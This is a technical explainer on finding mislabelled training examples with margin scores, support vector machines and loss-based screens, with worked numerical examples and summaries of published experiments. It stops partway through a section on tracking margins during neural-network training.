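# Detecting label noise in training data with margin-based and support-vector methods

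## What label noise is and what a margin says about a label

A labelled dataset is a collection of examples, such as photographs, scanned pages or emails, each with a label that names its class. A classifier is a model that learns from these examples to predict the class of new ones. The labels come from people, hand-written rules or web pages, and some of them are wrong. Wrong labels are usually called label noise, whatever their cause. In their survey *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise*, Frénay and Verleysen (2014) distinguish label noise from feature noise, which consists of errors in the measurements that describe an example. They report studies that found label noise more harmful, partly because an example has many features but only one label.

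Label noise is a worse problem for large neural networks because they can memorise wrong labels. Given enough training, they reach zero training error even on randomly assigned labels. If a photograph of a bird is labelled "dog", the network will eventually learn to call that photograph a dog by picking up useless details of the picture. One way to prevent this is to use a screen, a procedure that scores every training example and flags those whose labels are probably wrong. Margin-based screens measure how far an example lies on the wrong side of a decision boundary, or how much better another label would fit it. They can also be applied to preference pairs, where the label records which of two responses to a prompt somebody preferred.

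### How labels go wrong

The simplest model of label noise is symmetric, meaning that every wrong label is equally likely. For example, someone copying category codes from paper forms might occasionally type a wrong code at random. With K classes and an error rate ε, an example keeps its true label with probability 1 − ε and receives each of the other K − 1 labels with probability ε/(K − 1). Researchers often use this model because they can corrupt a clean dataset with it in a few lines of code.

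In real data, some labeling mistakes are usually more likely than others. A person sorting tiny, blurred pictures mistakes a truck for a car far more often than for a frog. This is asymmetric noise, in which the chance of an error depends on the true class and the wrong label tends to be that of a similar class. Noise can also be instance-dependent, meaning that the chance of an error depends on the particular example as well as its class. A typist transcribing telephone calls is more likely to write "fifty" for "fifteen" when the line is bad than when it is clear.

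Systematic errors occur when someone misapplies a rule throughout the data. For example, if an office marks every email containing the word "invoice" as spam, every genuine invoice gets the wrong label, and the data contains no correctly labelled invoices for comparison. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, note that companies often choose to label data with such rules, for instance in fraud detection, because expert time is scarce.

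Finally, some errors are deliberate, as when a fishmonger sells a cheap species under the name of an expensive one. Frénay and Verleysen leave these out of their survey and treat label noise as a random process with independent errors. Deliberate errors may be neither random nor independent.

### How many labels are wrong

To measure how well a screen works, one needs data with realistic errors and a known truth. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, built the benchmark that much of this work relies on, CIFAR-10N. They took the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, and had three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk label each image afresh. The original labels serve as the truth. From the three answers they made several label sets:

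- "aggregate" takes the majority vote, with a random pick when all three answers differ, and 9.03% of its labels are wrong;
- "random 1" takes the first answer for each image, and 17.23% are wrong;
- "worst" picks a wrong answer whenever any of the three workers gave one, and 40.21% are wrong.

The "worst" set is a stress test that no real annotator produced, though the errors in it were made by people. The workers swapped trucks and automobiles roughly 25 to 30% of the time and mistook animals mostly for other animals, while the remaining errors were thinly spread. Wei and colleagues describe the pattern as a mixture of symmetric and asymmetric noise, and their statistical tests indicate that the noise also depends on the instance. In CIFAR-100N, the companion set for 100 classes, a single worker labeled each image, and 40.20% of the labels are wrong.

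Ordinary datasets are not usually this bad, but recent audits found more errors than older estimates suggested. In 2021 *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten popular test sets. This is a lower bound because people checked only the candidates that an algorithm had proposed. Full relabelling gives higher figures. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, re-annotated the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, report on a team that spent about two years inspecting all 400,000 scanned pages of a document benchmark drawn from US tobacco litigation. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, ranging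 from 1.5% for résumés to 31% for letters.

These percentages depend on what counts as wrong. In the document benchmark, only 3.84% of pages had a wrong label for which a better one existed. Another 5.17% fitted none of the sixteen categories, and 1.49% fitted several. A third of the ImageNet images show objects of more than one class, so a single label can be correct and still omit most of what the image shows. Disagreement between annotators is also different from label error. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) points out that disagreement often reflects real uncertainty about the example, whereas a screen is meant to find a single assigned label that is incorrect. To cover the ambiguous cases, George and colleagues propose defining a label as wrong if its true probability, given the example, falls below some threshold. Nobody knows those true probabilities,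 so a screen has to use a score that ranks examples in about the same order.

### Three forms of the margin

The margin is one such score. It measures how much higher a model rates an example's assigned label than the best alternative, and it is negative when the model rates the alternative higher.

The oldest version belongs to linear classifiers with two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1. The classifier computes w·x + b from an example's feature vector x and predicts the class from the sign. The points where this value is zero form the boundary, and the signed distance of an example from the boundary is

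y(w·x + b) / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the vector w. Take w = (3, 4) and b = −5, so that ‖w‖ = 5. For the point x = (3, 4) the classifier computes 9 + 16 − 5 = 20, which puts the point 4 units from the boundary. With the label +1 its margin is 4. With the label −1 its margin is −4, and the example sits deep among the other class. The support vector machine, a classifier that chooses its boundary by these distances, builds on this form.

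A neural network with K classes ends in K numbers, called logits, which a last step converts into probabilities. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, define the margin of an example x with assigned label y as

M(x, y) = z_y − max z_i, with the maximum over all classes i other than y,

where z_i is the logit of class i. Suppose a picture with the label "dog" gets a logit of 2.1 for dog, 5.3 for bird and 0.4 for cat. Its margin is 2.1 − 5.3 = −3.2. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits, so this network rates "bird" about 25 times as probable as "dog".

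The two formulas are closely related because the last layer of a network is normally linear in the features h that the earlier layers compute. The difference between two logits is therefore (w_y − w_i)·h + (b_y − b_i), and dividing it by ‖w_y − w_i‖ gives the signed distance from the boundary between those two classes. The logit margin omits this division, so doubling the last layer's weights and biases doubles the logit margins without moving any example relative to a boundary. For this reason, raw logit margins from different networks are not comparable.

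Similarity gives a third version, which needs no boundary. A trained model represents each example as a vector in a feature space. One averages the vectors of all examples that carry a given label to get a mean μ_c for each class c, and then computes

m(x, y) = cos(h, μ_y) − max cos(h, μ_c), with the maximum over all classes c other than y.

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. An example with a cosine of 0.62 to the mean of its own class and 0.81 to the mean of another has a margin of −0.19. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to features and to other vectors derived from a model. It leaves each example out of the mean of its own class, since otherwise the example would count as evidence for its own label.

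### Why a wrong label stands out

All three margins assume that most of the labels near an example are right, so a wrong label contradicts those around it. Pleiss and colleagues explain how this contradiction arises inside a network. Training adjusts the weights a little for every example. The bird labelled "dog" pushes the network towards predicting "dog" for that picture, while the correctly labelled birds that resemble it push towards "bird". For most of training, the correctly labelled birds have more influence, so the picture's dog logit stays below its bird logit. The geometric methods instead use the fixed positions of examples in feature space. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection*, describe these methods as assuming that examples with correct labels form dense, coherent clusters and those with wrong labels appear as outliers.

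The surroundings of an example support its true label as long as that label is the most common one among them. In a group of similar examples that all belong to one class, with independent errors and symmetric noise, this holds when 1 − ε is greater than ε/(K − 1), or equivalently when ε < (K − 1)/K. With ten classes, the limit is 90% wrong labels. If every error goes to the same similar class, the limit drops to 50%. A systematic error can affect 100% of the labels within its group however low the overall error rate is, and the surroundings then support the wrong label.

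Larson and Leach found an example of this. Their benchmark contains copies of a placeholder page reading "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE", which fits none of the categories. Of the 494 pages with that phrase, 375 are labeled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that they trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for every one of the 54 such pages in the test set, including the 11 that had some other label. Those 11 therefore have negative margins and the other 43 have positive ones, although all 54 labels are wrong. Larson and Leach conclude that automated detectors need errors to be rare. From the arithmetic above, it seems enough for errors to be outvoted locally, but parts of their dataset don't meet even that weaker condition. Of the pages labeled "letter" to which they could assign a better label, 84% were memos.

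Label errors can also be hard to detect near a class boundary. Where two classes are about equally likely, as Frénay and Verleysen observe, a wrong label is neither rare nor odd-looking, and its margin will be close to zero like those of its neighbours.

The opposite failure is a correct label that looks wrong. The training set may contain few dogs that resemble a photograph of an uncommon breed but many foxes that do, which makes the correct label "dog" look like an error. George and colleagues generalize this to regions of data. In a dense region where nearly all the labels agree, a label that differs is very likely an error. In a sparse region with two or three conflicting labels, the data alone are not enough to determine whether one of them is a mistake, a class boundary runs through the region, or the classes really do mix there. These rare examples also tend to be worth keeping, because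 they contain most of a dataset's information about unusual cases and small subgroups.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how often each of the two causes occurs. He ran 66 classifiers on the ImageNet validation images and collected the 1,892 that all of them got wrong. Human relabellers had reached a verdict on 1,833 of these, and 61% of those had wrong labels, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. Unanimous failure is therefore strong evidence of a label error, but about four in ten of the labels flagged this way would be correct. Most of those correct labels belonged to images with several labelled objects. Only 11% of the 1,833 were hard images of the expected kind, with a single labelled object, a correct label and no classifier that named anything in the image.

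### The loss filter and confident learning

The loss filter is one of two usual alternatives to the margin. It ranks examples by their training loss, normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the assigned label, and flags the highest. It relies on what Fang and colleagues call the small-loss phenomenon, in which networks learn clean, simple examples before mislabelled ones. Like the margin, it can flag hard examples with correct labels, because they also have high losses. The loss equals the logarithm of 1 plus the sum of exp(z_i − z_y) over the other classes, and the largest term in that sum is exp(−M). With two classes, ranking by loss and ranking by logit margin therefore give the same order. With more classes, the orders can differ because the loss includes the logits of all the other classes, while the margin uses only the largest of them. Both scores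 also depend on when in training they are computed, because a wrong label that the model has learned to predict, called a fitted label, no longer has a high loss.

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) presents a method of the same name that uses held-out predictions, so the model has not already fitted the labels being checked. The method splits the data into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others. The threshold for each class j is the average predicted probability of j over the examples labelled j. If an example labelled "jaguar" has a predicted probability for "leopard" above the leopard threshold, and no other class that passes its own threshold has a higher probability, the method counts it as a mislabelled leopard. Because each class has its own threshold, a model that is overconfident about leopards does not cause the method to count every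 example as a leopard. The theory assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. Fang and colleagues object that the method also needs trustworthy probabilities, which training on corrupted labels tends to spoil, and the repeated training takes time.

### How to score a screen

Precision is the share of flagged examples whose labels are wrong. Recall is the share of all wrong labels that the screen flags. Used as a screen, Guo's unanimous failures have a precision of 61%. They make up 3.8% of the images, and 11.1% of all labels are wrong, so their recall is about 0.61 × 3.8 / 11.1, or 21%. The screen misses about four in five wrong labels because at least one of the 66 classifiers agreed with each of them. A looser rule would catch more wrong labels but also flag more correct ones.

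Unlike precision and recall, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or simply AUC in many papers) does not depend on the choice of cut-off. It is the probability that a screen scores a randomly chosen wrong label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

When errors are rare, a screen can have a high AUROC and still put many correct labels at the top of its list. Suppose 100 of 10,000 examples have wrong labels, and a screen ranks 495 of the 9,900 correctly labelled examples first, followed by all 100 errors. Each error outranks 95% of the correct labels, so the AUROC is 0.95, but a person checking the list from the top reads 495 correctly labelled examples before reaching the first error. The AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision across all levels of recall and is about 0.09 here.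 Its chance level is the share of wrong labels in the data, here 0.01, so an AUPRC is hard to interpret without the noise rate.

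## Finding wrong labels with a support vector machine

A mislabeled example has a negative margin only if the boundary stays roughly where it would be if all the labels were correct. If a classifier fits its boundary to every training example, all the margins are positive and can't be used to find the wrong labels. The support vector machine (SVM) usually avoids this by letting some examples lie on the wrong side of the boundary, with a penalty for each. After training, the penalty for each example is known, and the examples with the largest penalties are good candidates for checking.

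### The soft-margin objective

In its simplest form, an SVM is the two-class linear classifier introduced earlier, with output f(x) = w·x + b. Training aims for y·f(x) ≥ 1 on every example, to keep a band around the boundary free of examples. The band's edges, where f(x) is +1 or −1, are each 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so a smaller ‖w‖ means a wider band.

When some labels are wrong, there is often no boundary that meets this condition for every example. The soft-margin SVM therefore gives each example a slack ξ_i, the amount by which it falls short of the required 1, and minimises

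½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ_i, subject to y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0.

The constant C sets how heavily slack is penalized relative to the width of the band. At the solution, the slack of an example is max(0, 1 − y_i f(x_i)), also known as the hinge loss. An example with slack between 0 and 1 is inside the band but on the correct side of the boundary, and one with slack above 1 is on the wrong side. Examples with positive slack have the same order whether they are sorted by slack or by signed distance, because ‖w‖ is the same for all examples.

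Solvers usually work on an equivalent problem, the dual, which has one weight α_i for each training example:

maximise Σ α_i − ½ Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j), subject to 0 ≤ α_i ≤ C and Σ α_i y_i = 0.

For a straight boundary, K(x_i, x_j) is the dot product x_i·x_j, and the weights α_i determine the classifier through w = Σ α_i y_i x_i. Other kernels, or similarity functions, give curved boundaries. The examples with non-zero weight are the support vectors, and deleting all the others would leave the boundary unchanged. A ranking SVM uses the same objective on differences between the feature vectors of two items.

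The weight of an example says where it lies. To see why, attach a multiplier α_i to each margin constraint and a second multiplier μ_i to each constraint ξ_i ≥ 0. Setting the derivative with respect to ξ_i to zero gives α_i + μ_i = C. At the solution, a multiplier can be positive only if its constraint holds with equality, so α_i(y_i f(x_i) − 1 + ξ_i) = 0 and μ_i ξ_i = 0. This leaves three cases:

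- If α_i = 0, then μ_i = C, so the slack is zero. The example lies on the correct side, at the edge of the band or beyond it.
- If α_i is between 0 and C, both multipliers are positive. The slack is zero and y_i f(x_i) = 1, so the example lies exactly on the edge.
- If α_i = C, then μ_i = 0 and the slack may be positive. This is a bounded support vector.

An example on the wrong side of the trained boundary has a slack above 1, so its μ_i is zero and its weight is C. Every mislabelled example on the wrong side is therefore a bounded support vector. Correctly labelled examples inside the band are also bounded support vectors, because they have weight C too.

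### Two small examples

Suppose a training set has 17 points on a line. Four points at +1 and four at +3 are correctly labelled +1, and four at −1 and four at −3 are correctly labelled −1. The last point, at +2, is wrongly labelled −1. With C = 1, the solution is w = 1 and b = 0, so f(x) = x and the boundary is at zero.

| Position | Label | Number of points | Slack | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
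| +3 | +1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | +1 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| +2 | −1 (wrong) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| −3 | −1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The weights satisfy both conditions. The positive labels have a total weight of 4 × 0.5 = 2, and the negative labels have 4 × 0.25 + 1 = 2. The sum for w is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1. Nine of the 17 points are support vectors, but the mislabeled point is the only one that is bounded and the only one with slack. A reviewer who sorted the points by slack would find it first, without having to check the eight support vectors with correct labels.

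The table splits the weight evenly among identical points. A solver might instead put weight 1 on two of the four points at +1 and weight 0 on the other two, which gives the same boundary. The two points with weight 1 would then be bounded support vectors with no slack, so slack is a safer score than weight.

Suppose the wrong label at +2 is replaced by two points near the boundary. The point at +0.2 has the wrong label −1. The point at −0.2 has the label +1, which is correct but unusual for that position. The solution is still w = 1 and b = 0. Both points have a slack of 1.2 and a weight of 1, so the screen flags both and does not show which is the error. Changing C would not help. Reversing the line and swapping the labels +1 and −1 gives the same dataset with the two points exchanged, so any score that treats the classes alike must give both points the same value. Finding the error requires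 information from outside the data, such as the judgment of a person who looks at the two examples.

### Reviewing the support vectors

In *Support Vector Machines for Automatic Data Cleanup* (2000), Ganapathiraju and Picone used bounded support vectors to clean speech data. They trained SVMs to recognise speech sounds using labels from an older recogniser, many of which were wrong. Training went through the data in small working sets. If an example's weight stayed at its upper limit, C, from one iteration to the next, they treated the example as mislabelled and removed it during training. They acknowledged that such an example could also be an outlier or lie where two sounds overlap.

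In a two-dimensional test with the sounds "s" and "f", the rule found 87% of the mislabelled points. On a test set of 1,000 spoken sentences, the full system got 12.1% of words wrong without the cleaning step and 11.6% with it, a small improvement. The older recogniser got 12.7% wrong. Ganapathiraju and Picone do not report how many correctly labelled examples the cleaning step removed.

In *Label-Noise Reduction with Support Vector Machines*, Fefilatyev, Shreve and colleagues (2012) proposed having an expert check the support vectors for wrong labels. They tested this on two character-recognition datasets with random errors they had added, and on a large collection of plankton images with accidental human errors. Up to 99% of the wrong labels were among the support vectors.

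However, a high capture rate means little without the number of support vectors. If every example were a support vector, the capture rate would be 100%, but the expert would still have to check the whole dataset.

### Why noise produces more support vectors

The first worked example shows how this happens. Without the wrong label at +2, the boundary would be in the same place, but the points at +1 and −1 would need a total weight of 1 instead of 3. The extra weight cancels the wrong label's contribution to w. Each correct example can supply a weight of at most C, so as the number of wrong labels grows, more correct examples have to become support vectors.

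The eight points at +1 and −1 can still supply enough weight when there are two wrong labels at +2, but not when there are three. With three, the solution changes to w = 0.5 and b = −0.5, which moves the boundary to +1, where four correctly labeled points lie. Fifteen of the 19 points are now support vectors. Seven are bounded, and four of them have correct labels. The mislabeled points still have the most slack, but only 1.5, compared with 1 for the correctly labeled points at +1.

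In *Strategies to deal with Mislabeled Data*, Malik (2018) measured the effect on handwritten digits, printed letters, wines and breast tumours. Malik flipped a fixed share of the labels at random, trained an SVM, and repeated each experiment at least 30 times. The last column of the table gives the share of the data that a person had to check under the iterative method described below.

| Wrong labels | Support vectors, share of data | Wrong labels captured | Share checked, iterative method |
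|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31–50% | 98–100% | 13–20% |
| 20% | 52–66% | 98–100% | 23–29% |
| 30% | 70–79% | 96–100% | 34–40% |
| 40% | 86–90% | 98–100% | 46–53% |

The capture rate hardly changes down the table, but it becomes less informative as the share of wrong labels rises. On the digits with 10% wrong labels, 47% of the examples were support vectors, and these included 99% of the errors. About one support vector in five was mislabeled, twice the rate in the data as a whole. With 40% wrong labels, about 44% of the support vectors were mislabeled, barely more than the 40% expected in a random sample. Malik also tried 50%, where a two-class label carries no information. The support vectors then made up 93 to 97% of the data and contained 93 to 97% of the errors, as expected by chance.

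Malik replaced the 784 pixel values of each digit with 20 features from a small neural network. At 40% noise, this raised the capture rate from 90% to almost 100%, but it also raised the share of training examples that were support vectors from 80% to 90%. A support vector was therefore no more likely to be mislabeled than before.

### The iterative method

Ekambaram, Goldgof and colleagues (2016), in *Active Cleaning of Label Noise*, reduced the amount of checking with a second SVM. The procedure has four steps:

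1. Train an SVM on all the data and set its support vectors aside.
2. Train a second SVM on the remaining examples, which should have few wrong labels.
3. Use the second SVM to classify the support vectors, and give an expert those whose labels it contradicts most strongly.
4. Correct the errors that the expert finds, and repeat.

In the first worked example, step 1 sets aside nine points and leaves those at +3 and −3. The second SVM also has its boundary at zero. Its predictions match the labels at +1 and −1 and differ only from the wrong label at +2, so the expert checks one point instead of nine. In the second worked example, the second SVM's predictions differ from the labels of both points near the boundary, and the expert has to decide between them.

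The method works better than reviewing every support vector because the second SVM has not been trained on the labels it is used to check. Confident learning uses held-out predictions for the same reason, but it holds out random parts of the data, so the examples left for training are as noisy as the full dataset. The second SVM's training examples should be much cleaner.

Ekambaram's master's thesis, *Label Noise Cleaning Using Support Vector Machines* (2016), reports that this procedure removed around 95% of the wrong labels on four datasets, with the expert checking only about 14% of the training data. If 10% of the labels were wrong, as in his other experiments, about two in three of the examples the expert checked were real errors. In Malik's rerun, the expert checked 13 to 20% of the data at that noise level, which supports the 14% figure. At 40% noise, the expert had to check around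 half the data, but finding all the wrong labels would require checking at least 40% of it.

There are two arguments for checking support vectors. *Data Cleaning and Machine Learning* (2023), a literature review, attributes the first to Ekambaram's team: people make more mistakes on examples near the boundary because these are harder to label. The experiments with random errors rely on the second, that a wrong label far from the boundary must have weight C. The second argument is much stronger, because nearly every example close to the boundary is a support vector, so being one doesn't distinguish a wrong label there from the correct labels around it. Ekambaram later extended the method to two large real datasets and to deliberately chosen errors in his dissertation, *Active Cleaning of Label Noise Using Support Vector Machines* (2017).

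Malik objects that the number of examples to check in each round depends on the noise level, which is usually unknown. His single-round alternative averages the non-support vectors of each class and measures how far every support vector is from the two averages. An expert checks the half of the support vectors whose two distances are most similar, and the rest get the label of the nearer average. At 10% noise, this meant checking 16 to 25% of the data, which on every dataset was more than the iterative method needed. At 40% noise, it meant checking 43 to 45%, slightly less than the iterative method needed. The automatic relabelling also assumes that each class forms a single compact cluster, which would not hold for a class like "vehicle" that contains both bicycles and ships.

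A vote among classifiers can replace the expert. *Improved Majority Filtering Algorithm for Cleaning Class Label Noise in Supervised Learning* (Malik, Choi and colleagues, 2019) trains several classifiers on the non-support vectors and flags a support vector if most of them predict a different label. Malik's thesis describes an earlier version with three classifiers. At 10% noise, that version's precision was 92% on the wines but only 57% on the digits and 45% on the letters, so without an expert, more than half of the flagged letters would lose a correct label. Recall was between 86 and 99%. An ordinary majority vote, with classifiers trained on random parts of the data, was slightly more precise on the digits and letters at 10% noise. The main advantage of the support-vector version was speed, because it trains each classifier only once.

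### One-class machines

The SVMs so far compare two classes. A one-class SVM learns the extent of a single class and treats whatever lies outside as abnormal. In the version that Park, Kang and colleagues (2007), in *SVDD-based pattern denoising*, describe, the boundary is a ball in feature space. Training looks for a centre a and a radius R that minimise

R² + C Σ ξ_i, subject to ‖x_i − a‖² ≤ R² + ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0.

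As before, examples inside the ball have weight 0, those on its surface can have any weight from 0 to C, and those outside have weight C. To look for wrong labels, one fits a ball to all the examples that share a label and checks the support vectors.

On two character-recognition datasets with 10% random errors, Ekambaram and colleagues found that one-class machines captured around 85% of the wrong labels as support vectors and two-class machines around 99%. The one-class machines probably captured fewer because they ignore the other class. A badly written H labelled as a B lies inside the ball if its shape is within the normal range for a B, even if it looks much more like the Hs. A two-class machine can also compare it with the Hs. Using both kinds together gave only a marginal improvement, according to the highlights of *Active cleaning of label noise*.

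One-class machines are still useful when there is no second class to compare with, or when an example belongs to none of the available classes. The placeholder pages in the tobacco documents fit none of the classes, but 375 identical pages mislabeled "advertisement" would probably look like a normal part of that class, so a one-class machine could miss them.

### Choosing C and the kernel

If C is too small, the penalty for slack is too weak, and correctly labeled examples also become bounded support vectors. In the first worked example, the solution is the same for every C of at least 0.2. At C = 0.15, it changes to w = 0.75 and b = −0.25. The four correctly labeled points at +1 now have a slack of 0.5 and the maximum weight, so four of the five bounded support vectors have correct labels. The mislabeled point still has the most slack, at 2.25. A screen that sorts by slack is therefore less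 sensitive to C than one that flags every bounded support vector.

A curved boundary carries the opposite risk. The most common kernel for producing one is the radial kernel, K(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), which measures how close two examples are. A large γ makes the kernel narrow, so only very close examples count as similar.

With C = 1 and a kernel so narrow that points at different positions have practically zero similarity, the value of f at each position in the first worked example depends only on b and the weights of the points there. The SVM can satisfy every label at once, with b = −0.2 and f(+2) = −1. The wrong label has a slack of zero and a weight of 0.8, so it is no longer bounded. All 17 points are support vectors, so the capture rate of 100% is useless for finding the wrong label. The SVM has memorised that label, as a large neural network would.

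The 2016 paper by Ekambaram and colleagues describes the iterative method as independent of its parameters, based on experiments with four datasets. That may be true over a reasonable range of parameter values, but it can't be true for all of them, because with the narrow kernel above, step 1 would set aside the whole dataset and leave nothing to train the second SVM on.

A moderately curved boundary can be an advantage. *The effect of mislabeled phenotypic status on the identification of mutation-carriers* compared kernels for identifying carriers of a mutation from genetic data on dairy cattle. When 5% of the labels were wrong, the SVM missed 72% of the carriers with a linear kernel and 12.5% with a radial kernel. These results measure prediction, however, and a kernel that predicts better does not necessarily flag fewer correct labels as wrong.

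If there are no clean labels to tune on, one can at least avoid relying on a single run. *Label noise in subtype discrimination of class C G protein-coupled receptors* screened a database of protein sequences by how often SVMs misclassified each sequence and how large the error was. In *Self-Tuning One-Class Support Vector Machines for Data Classification*, Qian (2014) proposed a one-class SVM algorithm without parameters, intended especially for data with label noise.

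### The iterative method without an expert

Liu, Jin and Han (2026), in *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling*, compared their own screen with Active Label Noise Removal (ALNR), another name for the iterative method of 2016. Unlike the original, their version of ALNR ran without an expert, so it deleted the most suspicious support vectors in each round and stopped when no misclassified examples remained.

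The paper's own method scores each example by its effect on other data. It draws many random subsets, including each example with a fixed probability q, and measures a classifier's cross-validation error on every subset. An example's score is the average error over all the subsets that contain it. A wrong label slightly raises the noise level of each of those subsets, so its average should be slightly higher. The method deletes the worse half of the examples that score above a cut-off, and repeats the process until the error on the retained data stops falling.

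The difference it has to detect is tiny. With N examples, subsets that contain a given wrong label have an average noise level about (1 − q)/((N − 1)q + 1) higher than subsets that contain a given correct one. For 1,000 examples and q = 0.4, this is 0.15 percentage points. The random variation between subsets is much larger, and one illustration in the paper averages across a million subsets. Laxman, Mittal and Venkatesan (2013), in *Error Correction in Learning using SVMs*, had used random subsets more directly, by having many small SVMs vote on each label.

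The comparison covered eight two-class tasks with tumours, mushrooms, letters and digits, each repeated 50 times at every noise level. These are the averages at the lowest and highest levels:

| Wrong labels before | Method | Kernel | Wrong labels after | Correct labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | ALNR | linear | 1.1% | 89.4% |
| 10% | ALNR | radial | 1.0% | 86.0% |
| 10% | random subsets | linear | 1.0% | 90.1% |
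| 10% | random subsets | radial | 0.5% | 89.6% |
| 40% | ALNR | linear | 18.4% | 74.0% |
| 40% | ALNR | radial | 16.3% | 71.0% |
| 40% | random subsets | linear | 13.6% | 79.7% |
| 40% | random subsets | radial | 11.3% | 78.0% |

The random-subset method did better in every comparison, but at 10% and 20% noise the final classifiers' test errors differed by no more than half a percentage point. At 40% noise, the random-subset method gave test errors about 2 points lower. ALNR trains only two SVMs per round, so it may still be the more sensible choice when few labels are wrong.

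Both methods deleted many correct labels. In a set of 1,000 examples with 100 wrong labels, these averages mean that ALNR with a linear kernel would delete about 91 of the wrong labels and 95 of the 900 correct ones, a precision of only about 50%. With the radial kernel, it would delete about 126 correct labels. An expert would have kept the correct labels. The noise left after cleaning also suggests that expert review matters most when there are many errors. When Malik ran ALNR with expert review on brain-scan data from 323 people, noise fell from 40% to 6%, compared with 16 to 18% in the automatic version. This comparison is rough because the datasets are different.

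### Maximum margins on deep features

SVMs work poorly on raw photographs because the distance between two photographs' pixels is a poor measure of whether they show similar things. One remedy is to train a neural network first and then fit the SVM to its features. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (Forhad and Shi, 2026) does this in active learning, where a model repeatedly chooses which examples a person should label next. It reserves part of the labelling budget for checking old labels, and the same error-prone annotator both labels new examples and checks old ones.

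They choose the labels to check with two scores. The first is |f(x)|, the distance from the SVM's boundary, and the lowest values are the most suspicious. The second measures inconsistency with the other examples:

q(x) = Σ_i |K(x, x_i)·y − f(x)|.

The second score is high when the assigned label y disagrees with the SVM's output. The method adds the first score to the inverse of the second and sends the examples with the lowest totals back to the annotator. It starts by relying mainly on the first score and gradually shifts towards the second.

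The first score does not use the label. In the first worked example, the wrong label at +2 has |f(x)| = 2 and the eight correct points at +1 and −1 have |f(x)| = 1, so an annotator using this score would check all eight before reaching the wrong one. The score finds uncertain examples, which is useful if most errors occur near the boundary, but only the second score can reveal a wrong label far inside the other class.

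The results on detection are mixed. With 30% wrong labels on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Forhad and Shi report that the method initially found 25% of the wrong labels, while random checking found 57%. Later in training, the method found 43% and random checking found 16%. On CIFAR-10, the method's later advantage was small, at 21% against 17%. Models trained with the method were still more accurate than those trained with random checking at both stages, with 95% against 88% on MNIST at the later stage. Forhad and Shi attribute this to the early choices being the most harmful errors. That is plausible, but if so, the gain in accuracy is not good evidence that the method finds wrong labels well.

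### Losses that limit the cost of an error

Other methods aim to make the SVM itself less sensitive to wrong labels by changing its loss function. The hinge loss grows without limit the deeper an example lies on the wrong side of the boundary. The ramp loss stops increasing at a fixed ceiling, and the 0/1 loss is the same no matter how far an example falls short. Both are harder to optimise than the hinge loss because a solver can get stuck in a local optimum.

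In *Robust and sparse support vector machine via hybrid truncated loss*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a loss that rises from 0 to 1 as the shortfall 1 − y·f(x) goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger shortfalls. They report higher accuracy, better robustness to noise and fewer support vectors than with five other SVMs.

Having fewer support vectors can be a disadvantage when screening for wrong labels. In the first worked example, the wrong label at +2 falls short by 3, but under this loss its penalty is 1 instead of 3. Moving the boundary slightly does not change that penalty, so the wrong label has no influence on the solution and its weight is zero. The boundary at zero remains a solution, but the error is no longer a support vector. Someone who checked only the support vectors would miss it, along with every other error far on the wrong side. Sorting by shortfall would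 still find it, because its shortfall of 3 is the largest in the dataset.

*A Mathematical Programming approach to Binary Supervised Classification with Label Noise* (Blanco, Japón and Puerto, 2020) makes relabelling part of the training problem. The optimiser can change the labels of some observations while it fits the boundary. The output includes a list of proposed corrections, which need checking as much as any other flags. For the two points at +0.2 and −0.2, the optimiser would have no more information than the ordinary SVM about which label to change.

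## Recording margins while a neural network trains

Unlike a support vector machine, a large neural network usually fits even the wrong labels eventually, so the margins of mislabeled examples turn positive. But wrong labels take longer to fit than right ones. One can therefore record every example's margin after each epoch (one pass through the training data) and look for examples whose margins stayed low for most of training.

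### Why wrong labels take longer to fit

As described earlier, a bird labelled "dog" and the correctly labelled birds that resemble it push the network in opposite directions. Which push is stronger changes during training. To see how, suppose that there are only these two classes and that training adjusts only the last layer. A training step on any example then changes the mislabelled picture's margin by an amount proportional to

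2(1 − p) · s,

where p is the probability that the network gives to that example's assigned label, and s is the similarity of its features to the picture's (1 for the picture itself). The change is upwards if the example has the label "dog" and downwards if it has the label "bird".

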